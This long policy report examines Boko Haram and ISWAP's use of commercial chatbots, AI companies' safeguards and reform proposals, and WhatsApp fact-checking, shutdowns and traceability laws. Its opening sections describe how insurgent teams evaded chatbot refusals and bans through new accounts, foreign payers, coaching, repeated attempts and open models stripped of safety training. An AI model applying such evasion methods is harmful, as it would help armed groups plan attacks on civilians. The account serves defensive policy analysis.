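A group in Borno, the Nigerian state where much of the fighting takes place, could also run an offline model without a satellite connection, a foreign contact to pay for a subscription or a new account after a ban. But the group would need a fairly powerful computer, steady electricity and someone able to maintain it, and the best open models lag some months behind the strongest commercial ones. Commercial chatbots were the easier option for the factions in 2024 because they worked well enough and the obstacles were manageable. If companies make access much harder, some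 groups will probably move to open models, and the companies will no longer be able to monitor their use.

Improving commercial safeguards still has some value, because switching to an open model takes effort and skill, and a group that settles for a weaker model gets worse advice. But that value shrinks as open models improve, since a model six months behind the best one available in late 2026 is far better than anything Boko Haram used in 2024.

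Tech Against Terrorism asks governments to track the distribution of open models with the safety training removed, but does not want them to ban open models. It also proposes measures at the point where people share and evaluate models. The websites that host downloads can act on these proposals without help from Nigeria, but they can do nothing about a copy that a trainer carries across the border on a laptop.

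### Safeguards that depend on the state

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can block accounts related to a banned one, in addition to its usual refusals, bans and cooperation with law enforcement. Anthropic cited automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and added that "no single company can counter these threats alone". Neither company said in its published reply whether it had found the factions' accounts.

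AI companies can refuse requests and ban accounts without help from the Nigerian state. They can close an account in an ISWAP camp as easily as one in Toronto, but Boko Haram's teams came back through other accounts.

Companies could make it harder for banned users to return by checking identity or payment details. But where state records are patchy and papers are easy to borrow or forge, identity checks do little to stop determined users and shut out many honest people. In north-eastern Nigeria, these would include displaced people who lost their papers when they fled. The checks would hardly affect the factions, because contacts abroad helped them with accounts and subscriptions.

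Payments may be a better place to look, because if a supporter outside Nigeria pays for several accounts that connect through the same laptops, the trail runs partly through a country where banks keep records and police can obtain them. Boko Haram's AI use is also easier to recognise because a few teams send a steady stream of questions about trenches, captured guns and ambushes, rather than hundreds of fighters each asking one question.

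*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two ways in which AI could raise the risk of bomb attacks. It could give plotters more skill, or it could make them harder to detect, for instance because they no longer need to ask other people for help. The second would be a serious loss for police who rely on intercepting a plotter's messages to an expert. Adopting chatbots made Boko Haram easier to detect, at least at first, because it required trainers, equipment, payments and repeated contact with foreigners, all of which intelligence services could look for. This may not last, because members who have learned how to use the chatbots can teach the next group themselves.

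Referral to the police depends most heavily on the state. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Canadian officers could have visited the owner of the banned ChatGPT account if OpenAI had told them about it. Police cannot make such a visit to an ISWAP camp. Information about an imminent attack might help the army, if it arrived in time and the base had enough soldiers. Passing on a user's identity would be more dangerous, because a VPN can make the location wrong and an account may be in the name of somebody who never used it. A company's tip could lead to the arrest of a displaced man whose documents an insurgent had borrowed.

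The safest referral would often be to authorities in another country, such as the one where a trainer lives or a subscriber pays. Like the transfer of Facebook's data on the Myanmar army to UN investigators, this would keep the evidence away from local police. It could be much faster, because the aim would be to cut off support rather than prepare a trial.

### What people proposed after the study

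Juelich's main recommendation to AI companies is to test their safeguards against organised users. Most tests, including the terrorism benchmark, simulate a stranger who asks once. Her interviewees shared methods, took advice from coaches, tried again after a refusal and moved between accounts. A realistic test would let a team use several accounts over several weeks and learn from its failures, and would measure how long the safeguards held. It should also measure whether the company noticed, because a team that goes undetected for two years is a greater threat than one that gets a useful answer but loses all its accounts the next day.

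Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to treat terrorism as a separate category and test models for it before releasing them. Western governments have been pressing companies to submit their strongest models for security review, but the organisation says these reviews mainly cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Help with a raid on one army base would fall outside those reviews and below the threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

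Rebecca Hersman, an American national security expert, has proposed a fusion centre where government officials with security clearance and representatives of AI companies would share what they know. The companies see suspicious accounts, the agencies hold classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich hear from people who were there. Hersman argues that this information would be more useful if combined, and that the centre could also test models in secret, without publishing details that would help attackers.

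The case for sharing information is strong because Boko Haram used six companies' products, and each company saw only part of the activity. But a centre built around American security clearances would probably leave out the Nigerian officers and local journalists who know what the insurgents are doing. It would be more useful against a plot to attack a Western city than in the war around Lake Chad. Companies would also need clear rules about what they may disclose, since a list of Nigerians who asked a chatbot about explosives would include students, quarry workers and reporters.

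Chow describes growing calls for the United States and China to discuss terrorists' use of chatbots in their talks on AI safety. The factions used products from both countries, so they could still turn to Chinese chatbots if only American firms made an agreement.

African institutions have fewer options. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy concentrates on innovation and governance but names security as a priority. GNET found little research on how governments could use AI against terrorists. A strategy can commit member states to cooperate, but none of them can compel OpenAI or DeepSeek to answer a request within hours. They could at least ask each company for a named contact who reads reports from the region, like the one OpenAI promised Canadian police after Tumbler Ridge.

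By early August 2026, little of this had gone beyond proposals. Hersman was still arguing for her centre. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told the Washington Examiner that it was working with partners to monitor AI and strengthen the country's cyber defences. That work has little to do with insurgents asking chatbots about trenches. The companies had described their existing safeguards. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* noted that military action alone had not contained Boko Haram and ISWAP, whose strength predates their use of chatbots.

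## Fact-checking inside WhatsApp: field experiments

Boko Haram's questions went to companies that could refuse to answer them, but no company reads rumours as they move through WhatsApp groups. Corrections therefore have to come from someone a group member has asked or already trusts. Researchers have tested several ways of getting corrections to WhatsApp users. Most of them changed what people knew or believed, usually by a small amount, but none of the experiments took place while a crowd was gathering.

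### From a forwarded message to a reply

A tipline is a WhatsApp account where users can send suspicious messages and receive fact-checks. PROTO, an Indian media-training company, ran the first official tipline during the 2019 general election, using software from the non-profit Meedan. By 2021 the six Indian fact-checking organisations in the Ekta consortium each ran their own. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) tracks 580 text claims that 451 people sent to the consortium between March and May 2021, during state elections and a deadly wave of Covid-19. Hale works for both Meedan and the University of Oxford.

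The organisation advertises its number, and a user who doubts a message forwards it there. This leaves the encryption intact, because the tipline is just another recipient. Software then looks for an existing fact-check on the same claim. For text, a language model usually turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists by their cosine similarity, a score that is close to 1 when the messages have similar meanings and near 0 when they have little in common.

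Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a stored fact-check about kidnappers has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a new message has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A message about petrol prices with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. If the operator accepts anything above 0.9, the person who asked about kidnappers gets the old fact-check immediately, and the petrol message goes to a member of staff. A lower threshold would answer more people immediately but send more of them the wrong fact-check.

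Matching is harder when the same rumour also circulates as a voice note or a video. Only about 38% of the tips sent to the consortium were text, and Shahi and Hale did not time the rest.

When nothing matches, a fact-checker investigates, using sources such as government portals, academics and doctors, and sends the result to the user later. This took 2.92 days on average, with Telugu, a low-resource language, taking 3.2 days and English 2.15. About 94% of claims received a response within four days, but about two-thirds of all claims were marked as out of scope, inconclusive or in need of more information. In one of these cases, the sender had written that the matter was serious and asked for somebody to talk to.

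Where institutions are weak, fact-checkers would take longer to answer or be unable to answer at all. In 2021, for example, an Ethiopian fact-checker could not have used a government portal to check what government accounts were claiming about Tigrayans.

Tiplines also help find rumours early. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, compared tips from India's 2019 election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. The tipline covered the most popular content well and often received it before it appeared in those groups. A trusted radio station or police force could use a feed of these tips even if few of the people it reaches had heard of the tipline.

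### Who pays for the checking

Users pay only for their mobile data, so someone else has to pay the fact-checkers' salaries. WhatsApp commissioned the 2019 project in India. Its parent company, Meta, also pays independent organisations to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. That programme does not cover private messages, but some of the same organisations run tiplines, and the income helps keep the tiplines open.

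In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States but keep it in other countries for the time being. Tiplines that depend on Meta's money could therefore lose it through a decision that nobody in Lagos or Hyderabad can influence. If that happened, software could still return old fact-checks, but nobody would investigate new rumours.

### Messages from a sender people know

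An organisation with subscribers can send a correction to all of them, while a tipline reaches only people who ask. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, tested this approach during Zimbabwe's first Covid-19 lockdown with Kubatana, a civil society organisation that had been sending information on civil and human rights since 2001.

Kubatana had about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers on 133 broadcast lists. In each of two weeks, the researchers randomly chose which lists would get a message on Monday and which would get it on Saturday. They sent out a survey on Thursday, when only the Monday lists had received the message. The first week's message explained how the virus spread, so only the second, about fake cures, debunked a rumour.

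The Monday group scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions, enough to move an average person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. In Zimbabwe, this meant roughly seven percentage points more correct answers.

Few people admit to breaking a lockdown, so the researchers used a list experiment to measure behaviour. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities, and others saw the same list with a fifth, visiting friends or family. Everyone reported only how many of the activities they had done. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who had made a visit. That share was 37% among those who had not yet received the message and 7% in the Monday group.

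A fall of 30 percentage points is very large for one message. It was statistically significant, but it is only a rough estimate based on 868 survey responses, from 1–2% of subscribers each week. Kubatana's subscribers had also chosen to hear from a human rights organisation, so they were probably more willing than most Zimbabweans to believe it. Even they may have tired of the extra messages, since half as many answered the survey in the second week.

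Africa Check, a fact-checking non-profit based in South Africa, took part in a longer test. Between October 2020 and September 2021, researchers used Facebook advertisements to enrol 8,947 WhatsApp users, who were mostly young, urban and educated. Those in the treatment groups received three fact-checks every two weeks for six months. Some got one-sentence summaries with links, and others got four- to eight-minute podcasts. One podcast included a sympathetic discussion of how worry for relatives leads people to believe rumours. Most participants in these groups could also earn money in monthly quizzes about the fact-checks.

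About half of those enrolled completed the final survey. People who received fact-checks and the paid quizzes were 0.06 standard deviations better at telling true stories from false ones, including stories Africa Check had not covered. They were also 0.11 standard deviations more sceptical of conspiracy theories. Without the payments, people were less attentive and hardly improved. The one-sentence texts worked at least as well as the podcasts, although participants opened only about 11% of the links.

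Participants still got their news from the same places and did not check claims more often. Those who received the texts or the sympathetic podcast reported sharing less content from social media, by about 0.11 standard deviations. The programme also made people slightly more favourable to the government, perhaps because many of the debunked rumours had attacked it. That may have been a fair correction in South Africa, but greater trust in official information could do harm in a country like Myanmar, where the army secretly ran hate pages.

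### Teaching people to judge for themselves

Fact-checks can cover only a small share of rumours, so some programmes teach people to judge messages themselves. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested an hour of face-to-face training in an experiment with 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar during the 2019 election. The trained group learned to use two tools for verifying information and received a flyer with tips and corrections to four false political stories. Two weeks later, they were on average no better at spotting misinformation than the untrained group.

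A much longer course did better. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a Bihar state agency to enrol about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Half the villages got four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks on biases, sources and false health claims, while the rest got English conversation classes so both groups would put in similar effort. The researchers compared students by the class they were offered, including those who skipped sessions.

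Students in the misinformation classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on a measure that combined judging news items and deciding whether to share them. In a smaller follow-up four months later, they were 0.26 standard deviations better at telling true from false, and 0.31 better on political stories, although the classes had covered only health. Their parents also became better at telling true from false.

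Only 11.5% of the students owned a mobile phone, so the trial is weak evidence of how they would behave in a WhatsApp group. It is better evidence about rumours people hear at home, which matters in countries where most people are offline. The trial also depended on a functioning state. The agency supplied 100 libraries and promised students a certificate, and inspectors checked that the 50 teachers turned up. All of this would be hard to provide in an area under attack by insurgents.

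### Switching off the videos

Another approach is to reduce how much people see. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. They randomly assigned some to turn off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio for three weeks and not to open any by hand. They chose media files because most viral misinformation on Brazilian WhatsApp takes those forms.

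People in this group remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also remembered less of the true news, but the drop was smaller. On average they were no better at judging which rumours were false, and no less polarised. Those who usually received political content several times a day got better at judging rumours, while those who rarely received any got worse.

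*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* extended the test to Brazil, India and South Africa in 2024. For four weeks, some participants avoided media files and others limited WhatsApp to 10 minutes a day. The final sample was 2,220 people (Ventura and Tucker 2025, *Deactivation Experiments*). Participants again saw less misinformation and less political news, but their political attitudes did not change. Ordinary users would be unlikely to keep this up, since the researchers had to pay participants.

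### Beliefs, sharing and behaviour

The table compares the four programmes that had a measurable effect. The numbers are not directly comparable, because each study built its own scale.

| Programme | Knowledge, belief or recall | Sharing | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubatana's messages, Zimbabwe | Knowledge up 0.26 | None reported | Lockdown visits down 30 points |
| Africa Check's fact-checks, South Africa | Telling true from false up 0.06 | Down 0.11 for two of four formats | No more checking of claims |
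| Classes, Bihar | Telling true from false, with sharing decisions, up 0.32 | Part of the same score | No overall rise in acting against misinformation |
| No media files, Brazil | Recall of false rumours down 0.38, belief unchanged | None reported | None reported |

The sharing results are based on what participants said they did or would do, and none of these studies reports how many messages they actually forwarded.

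Changing people's beliefs may also reduce forwarding less than expected. *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation* (2025) draws on interviews and chats with 40 WhatsApp users in India, who described passing on doubtful messages "just in case" they were true. A mother who thinks a kidnapping warning is 90% likely to be false may still forward it to her sister, because a needless warning seems harmless. A fact-check that raises her doubt from 70% to 90% would count as a success in a survey, but the rumour might spread just as widely.

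### Three days against two

Gunmen reached the checkpoint in Jaramana one to two days after the recording attributed to Marwan Kiwan began to spread, depending on which report of its first appearance is right. If somebody had sent it to a tipline at once, and the fact-checkers had taken the Indian average of 2.92 days, or 70 hours, the reply would have come after the first shots. If the recording went viral at 11 p.m. on Saturday, the reply would have arrived at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, 19 hours after the shots. If it began to spread at midnight on Sunday, the reply would have arrived about 44 hours after them.

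These figures are rough. Shahi and Hale's averages for each language imply an overall average nearer 2.6 days, which would still have been about half a day too slow. But they measured the delay from when a tip arrived, and most rumours have been circulating for a while by then.

Fact-checking had a better chance of helping in Dhule, because the kidnapping rumour had been spreading for about a week before the killings in Rainpada. An average fact-check begun on the first day would have been ready four days before the killings. The photographs in the video were five years old, so a tipline that already had a fact-check of them could have replied immediately.

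Someone in those villages would still have had to ask about the video, and the answer would have had to spread as far as the video did. WhatsApp's forwarding limits slow corrections as much as rumours.

### Who has to speak up

Critics object that all these programmes leave ordinary users to deal with a problem that a company's product helped to create. Most of the people interviewed for *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation* said they wanted to correct others, but only two of the 40 could give an example of doing so. Correcting people felt rude, especially if they were older or of higher status. Group administrators tended to be senior men, and a member who wanted a hateful post removed had to ask one of them in person. When one man refused to share material he found offensive to Muslims, group members told him he did not love his country.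 Participants thought WhatsApp should do this work, and the chapter argues that the burden falls hardest on women and religious minorities, whom the messages often target.

Defenders of fact-checking can reply that some of these programmes require very little of users. Kubatana and Africa Check did the checking themselves and sent the results. A tipline lets a daughter privately check her uncle's message without having to contradict him. Shahi and Hale also cite research finding that people often pass on a correction when it comes from somebody close to them, so a few willing group members may be enough. In the Bihar course, students practised disagreeing with a parent through role-play, and parents' judgement did improve.

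The reply is weaker for the most dangerous groups. The neighbours in the hypothetical market town believe the police chief's warning, so none of them would send it to a tipline. In the Indian data, 59 people sent about a third of the claims, which suggests that tiplines serve a small number of people who regularly doubt what they receive.

WhatsApp could do more fact-checking without reading users' messages. Shahi and Hale describe a proposal to check images on the phone itself against a list of those that fact-checkers have already debunked. Users would not have to request a check, and their messages would stay on the phone. However, the check would catch only images on the list, and a government could press the company to add a photograph of a massacre.

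### AI assistants as fact-checkers

Meta added an AI assistant to WhatsApp in 2024, so users in many countries can ask about a claim without leaving the app. An assistant replies within seconds, while a tipline may take three days. But most of that time is spent finding evidence, and an assistant that searches the web an hour after a rumour starts may find only the rumour and a denial. In Jaramana, it could have repeated Kiwan's statement but could not have established who was speaking.

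People may believe the assistant anyway. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans discussed headlines with chatbots. Their trust in false headlines fell and their trust in true ones rose, whether or not the chatbot shared their politics. They also changed their minds when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive. During an election, that makes people's judgments somewhat less accurate. But an assistant that wrongly confirmed a warning about an attack on a bus would make the militia more credible.

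Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether a chatbot's help lasts. In a web survey, about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with true or false captions. One group got no correction, one got links, one got a written explanation, and one worked through five steps with a chatbot that asked questions before giving a verdict. The chatbot group improved most at first, though only by 0.097 standard deviations. All three kinds of help made people less willing to share false claims, by about 0.12.

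A week later, without any help, none of the groups kept its advantage. The chatbot group had lost ground against people who had received no correction, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India this happened even with claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that a friendly conversation leads people to trust the verdict instead of learning how to reach it. The chatbot ran on a 2024 model. A more capable one might make this worse, because users would have even less reason to check claims themselves. The group given links, the simplest form of help, lost the least ground over the week.

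## Internet shutdowns, traceability laws and phone searches

Fact-checks reach a WhatsApp group only if a member asks for one or already trusts the sender. Governments that cannot see into group chats have blunter measures that don't need the members' cooperation. They can order a network shutdown, which cuts internet access or blocks particular apps. They can pass a traceability law, which makes a messaging service identify who first sent a message. Police and soldiers can also take people's phones and read the chats. These measures can help only if the government wants to stop the violence, and in Myanmar the army was inciting it.

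### How often governments cut the network

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. They compiled the figures for Access Now, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against shutdowns. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11. The count roughly indicates how often shutdowns happen but poorly reflects their scale. Iraq's 36 nationwide cuts during exams, for example, count as only six shutdowns, one for each exam period.

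War was the most common trigger for the third year running, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries, including Myanmar, India, Ethiopia, Syria and Nigeria. Another 64 accompanied protests and political instability. Indian law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, but elsewhere authorities acknowledged only about a third of the shutdowns they imposed during protests. In Myanmar, resistance forces have also restricted the internet, citing security.

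Some shutdowns target a single app. On 16 June 2026 India blocked Telegram for six days, around the re-run of a national medical entrance exam. The block affected 150 million people, according to *No Safe Harbour* (Narayan, 2026). The Delhi High Court upheld it on 19 June. *From Post To Platform* (Singh, 2026) accepts that the law's wording allows officials to block a whole platform, but criticises the judges for setting no limit on when officials may do so.

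### Sri Lanka's blocks of 2018 and 2019

In late February 2018, a mob in the Sri Lankan town of Ampara attacked a Muslim-owned restaurant because of a false rumour that its food contained sterilisation pills. Days later a lorry driver from the Sinhalese majority died after a group of Muslim men beat him, and Sinhalese crowds burned Muslim homes, shops and mosques around the city of Kandy. At least two people died. The government declared a state of emergency on 6 March and blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and Viber the next day, about three days after the attacks began.

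The violence soon subsided, but the government had also imposed a curfew, sent in troops and arrested alleged ringleaders, so nobody can say how much the block contributed. Many users got round it with VPNs. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, a Sri Lankan researcher who collected Facebook posts from the period, found that many people were still posting. The block got Facebook's attention. Sri Lankan officials told the New York Times that the company had done little about their hate speech complaints until then.

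The government used the measure again after Islamist suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in churches and hotels on Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019. It blocked the main platforms within hours, citing false reports, and kept most of the block in place for nine days. The block also cut off WhatsApp for people trying to find out whether their relatives were alive.

On 13 May the Sri Lankan government blocked social media platforms again, after a quarrel over a Facebook comment led a crowd in the town of Chilaw to attack Muslim shops and mosques. The worst attacks came later that day, when mobs moved through towns in the north-west and killed a Muslim man. The riots might have spread further if Facebook had been available, but people already in the streets could continue without it.

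### Do shutdowns reduce violence?

Officials shut down the internet where they expect trouble, so places with shutdowns will tend to have more violence than places without them, even if the shutdowns reduce it.

The political scientist Jan Rydzak tried to avoid this problem in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) by tracking protests across India in 2016 day by day. (A bandh is a general strike.) During a shutdown, each further day of protest brought more violence than he would have expected had people stayed online. Shutdowns had an inconsistent effect on peaceful protest, and they did not reliably reduce protest over several days in any scenario. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march needs organisers who can agree a route and keep order, while a riot needs very little coordination.

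His comparison does not fully solve the problem, because a police chief may have intelligence, unavailable to researchers, that a situation is about to get worse. That would make shutdowns look more harmful than they are and could hide a modest benefit. The study is therefore better evidence against a large calming effect than proof that shutdowns cause riots. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (2020), by Rydzak and two colleagues, examined African countries and again found no consistent sign that cutting the network ended protests.

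Outages that were not ordered in response to unrest provide a fairer test. Schutte and colleagues studied the Indian network Koo and found that the link between hashtags and attacks weakened during such outages. This is some of the best evidence for shutdowns, because it suggests that cutting the connection can interrupt one way that posts lead to violence. But the study covers a single small network and does not show that the total number of attacks fell.

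South Sudan's government had a stronger reason than most to block social media. Alphonso and colleagues note that in January 2025 it banned Facebook, TikTok and other platforms on the grounds of preventing violence. Videos of killings of South Sudanese people in neighbouring Sudan had led to deadly attacks on Sudanese traders. The killings were real, so fact-checking the videos could not have calmed people. The regulator lifted the ban within about a week, but nobody has measured whether it saved lives.

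These cases suggest that a shutdown might help if it covered one or two apps in a small area for a few days, left phone calls working so that people could ring the police, and gave officers time to arrive. It would have to begin before the crowd formed, which Sri Lanka's government did not manage in 2018. In Rainpada, an official would have had to act on the rumour in the week before the killings.

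### Lost warnings and delayed evidence

A government at war can use an internet shutdown as part of an attack. In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared internet blackouts in Syria with daily records of people killed by the Assad government and found that killings rose markedly during blackouts. The blackouts may not have caused the deaths, but Gohdes argues that the government timed the blackouts to support its military operations. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that the blackouts protected civilians.

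Rosson and Anthonio linked 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 to grave abuses such as murder, torture and apparent war crimes. They counted shutdowns that occurred in the same area and period as the abuses, so the figure does not measure how many were intended to hide abuses.

In late January 2025, local forces loyal to Myanmar's army cut the internet and phone lines in Tamu, a township on the Indian border, while the army was bombing nearby towns. Residents could no longer warn one another about aircraft, but they had learned to treat the loss of signal as a warning. An aid worker described people running to underground shelters the moment it dropped. In Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the authorities cut the internet on 23 January 2025 as the M23 rebels advanced on the city. A UN humanitarian official reported that relief work remained "severely hindered" without it.

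Evidence can survive a shutdown if people keep recording. During a five-day nationwide blackout that began in Tanzania on 29 October 2025, people filmed police shooting at protesters. Activists got some of the footage out in small batches, and the rest became important evidence once the connection returned. The delay still severely limited what foreign governments and journalists could do about the killings.

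Fighters may be better prepared for a shutdown than the people around them. ISWAP has satellite internet, so if the army cut mobile service in Borno, villagers would lose their means of calling for help while the group's commanders stayed online. Governments have started to cut satellite connections too. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 such cuts in seven countries in 2025, including Myanmar and Syria, compared with four in 2024.

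### India's traceability rule

A traceability law is meant to find one person rather than silence everyone, as a shutdown does. India's IT ministry, MeitY, adopted the best-known example in February 2021, after the lynchings of 2017 and 2018. MeitY's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) justifies the rules partly as a response to viral messages that had led to riots and mob killings.

Rule 4(2), reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 4(2) in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* (2021), requires messaging services with at least five million registered users in India to make it possible to identify the "first originator" of a message. A court can order a trace, and so can the official who authorises interception, in practice the most senior civil servant in the home ministry or a state's home department. The order must include a copy of the message,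 so the police must already have obtained it from a group member, an informer or a seized phone.

The rule contains real safeguards. An order must concern an offence punishable by at least five years in prison, in areas such as national security, public order, incitement, rape or child sexual abuse. Officials may not use an order if a less intrusive method would identify the sender. The company does not have to disclose the contents of any message or anything about other users. But "public order" is a broad category, and an order can come from an official of the same government that wants the name, rather than from a judge.

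### Two ways to trace a message

WhatsApp keeps no record that would let it comply with a traceability order, because its servers carry encrypted messages and the company cannot tell which are copies of each other. To comply, it would have to change the app in one of two ways.

One way to make messages traceable is to attach the sender's identity to every new message and keep it attached when the message is forwarded. V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, proposed this to an Indian court in 2019. The app could show this tag to recipients, or encrypt it so that only WhatsApp could read it, after receiving a lawful order. Manoj Prabhakaran, a cryptographer at IIT Bombay, objected that a determined offender could use a modified app to attach somebody else's number. The system would then catch careless offenders and might incriminate innocent people.

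The other is to store a hash of every message, which is a short string of characters computed from the text or file. The same input always gives the same hash. WhatsApp would log each message's hash with the sender and the time. When the police supplied a copy of a message, the company would calculate its hash and look for the earliest match. Indian officials suggested a version of this in 2021.

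Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so anyone who crops or re-compresses a video starts a new trail. The log would also have to cover every user, because nobody knows in advance which messages will need tracing. If India's 500 million WhatsApp users each sent 40 messages a day, the log would grow by 20 billion entries daily. A hash cannot be turned back into the message, but anyone with access to the log could calculate the hash of an opposition leaflet's text and list everyone who had sent it, without decrypting any chats.

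Cryptographers have designed less intrusive systems. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2019), by Nirvan Tyagi, Ian Miers and Thomas Ristenpart, describes one in which the company stores a small encrypted pointer with each message. When a recipient reports a message, their phone supplies the key that lets the company follow the pointers back through each forward to the source. Messages that nobody reports stay untraceable. This removes the searchable log, but copying and pasting still breaks the chain, and the trace exposes everyone who passed the message on. A soldier who has taken a recipient's phone could also start a trace by reporting a message from it.

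### WhatsApp's court challenge

WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, arguing that tracing would violate users' rights to privacy and free speech and could endanger journalists and activists, according to Bar and Bench's *Making messages traceable is against privacy, free speech*. At a hearing in April 2024, its lawyer told the judges that no other country had such a rule, Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024) reports. The lawyer also said the company would have to close in India if it had to break encryption, according to Outlook Business' *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?*. There is some reason to doubt that threat, since India is WhatsApp's biggest market.

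The court had still not decided the case by August 2026, when *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026) cited a European precedent. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken protection for all users. The judgment does not bind Indian courts, and the Indian government can reply that it is asking for a name, not the contents of a chat.

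In November 2025 India's telecoms department also directed messaging apps that identify users by Indian mobile numbers to stop working when the user removes the SIM card, a rule known as SIM binding (Gupta and Gupta, *India's SIM-binding mandate*). WhatsApp offered to apply the rule only to high-risk users, but the government reportedly refused (Kanchwala, *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government*, 2026). WhatsApp has until the end of 2026 to comply, and its case against tracing continues, according to Deccan Chronicle (*WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum*, 2026).

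Tracing and SIM binding would reinforce each other, because tracing leads to an account and SIM binding would tie that account more closely to a phone and to the SIM card's registered owner. Where people borrow SIM cards or register them with forged papers, the registered owner may know nothing about the message.

### Why the first sender may be the wrong person

Even perfect tracing would often miss the person who turned a message into incitement. In the version of the invented market town example where the police chief's warning is genuine, tracing the recording would lead to the chief, who sent it first. The militia member turns the warning into incitement by adding a separate message, which on its own is only an address.

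The first people to send the photographs in the Dhule kidnapping video were probably Syrians documenting the attack on Ghouta. When a message comes from abroad, India's traceability rule treats the first sender inside the country as the originator. An order to trace one of the photographs could therefore lead to an Indian who had shared news of the attack with a friend. Tracing the finished video would work better, but it might lead only to the first person who copied it into WhatsApp from another site.

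The activist who says he made the Kiwan recording also says that others spread it. It became so dangerous because it carried Kiwan's name, which someone else may have added. AI makes it even harder to trace a rumour to its source. If a group generates a hundred versions, each has its own first sender, and the police would need a copy of every version.

Tracing is more useful against organised campaigns. If tracing orders for dozens of different messages kept leading to the same few accounts, investigators would have evidence of an operation that no individual group member could see. The chain messages of September 2017 in Myanmar might have been such a campaign, but military intelligence reportedly sent them, and under a rule like India's only the authorities could have ordered the trace. They would have had more use for tracing whoever first sent a video of soldiers burning a village. If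 the records existed, UN investigators might eventually obtain them, as they did with Facebook's data on the army's pages, but by then the government would have had access for years.

### Phone searches

An official with an unlocked phone can read its messages without breaking encryption or tracing anything. Cameroon's government has been fighting separatists in its two English-speaking regions since 2017, after protests by lawyers and teachers against the dominance of French. It cut off the internet there for about three months in early 2017. *Policy Directions on Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Schumann showing that state agents routinely seize and inspect the phones of suspected Anglophone dissenters. At a checkpoint, a soldier may scroll through someone's WhatsApp chats and photographs.

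Police search phones in democracies too. Alphonso and colleagues report accusations that local police in India have unlawfully pressured people into revealing their private chats. In October 2021, videos showed police in Hyderabad stopping young men on the street and searching their messages for words such as "ganja".

A phone search authorised by a judge can be the fairest of these measures. It affects one suspect, leaves everybody else's encryption intact, and shows the whole conversation, including who added an address to a recording and who told the others to bring petrol. In Dhule, police worked from onlookers' videos. A traceability order would have given them only the name of whoever first sent the kidnapping video.

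A checkpoint search has none of these protections, and the contents of a phone are easy to misread. WhatsApp can save incoming pictures automatically, so a man in forty groups may have a picture of a separatist flag on his phone that he has never looked at. A photograph of a burned house could show a relative's home, be evidence of an army crime, or be a trophy. One unlocked phone also reveals the numbers and messages of other people in the owner's groups.

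Disappearing messages reduce what a searcher can find, but an empty phone or an unusual app can arouse suspicion. In 2015 Turkish authorities charged two Vice News journalists and their translator with aiding a terrorist organisation, and cited their possession of encryption software as evidence, according to Alphonso and colleagues. Both soldiers and insurgents can search phones at roadblocks, so a villager who deletes everything that might anger one side could still have something that angers the other.

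### Scanning messages before encryption

Some governments want messaging apps to check pictures and text on the phone before encrypting them, which is often called client-side scanning. The software may compare an item with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, or use a classifier to judge material it has not seen before. If it flags the item, it warns the user, blocks the message or reports it, depending on the design.

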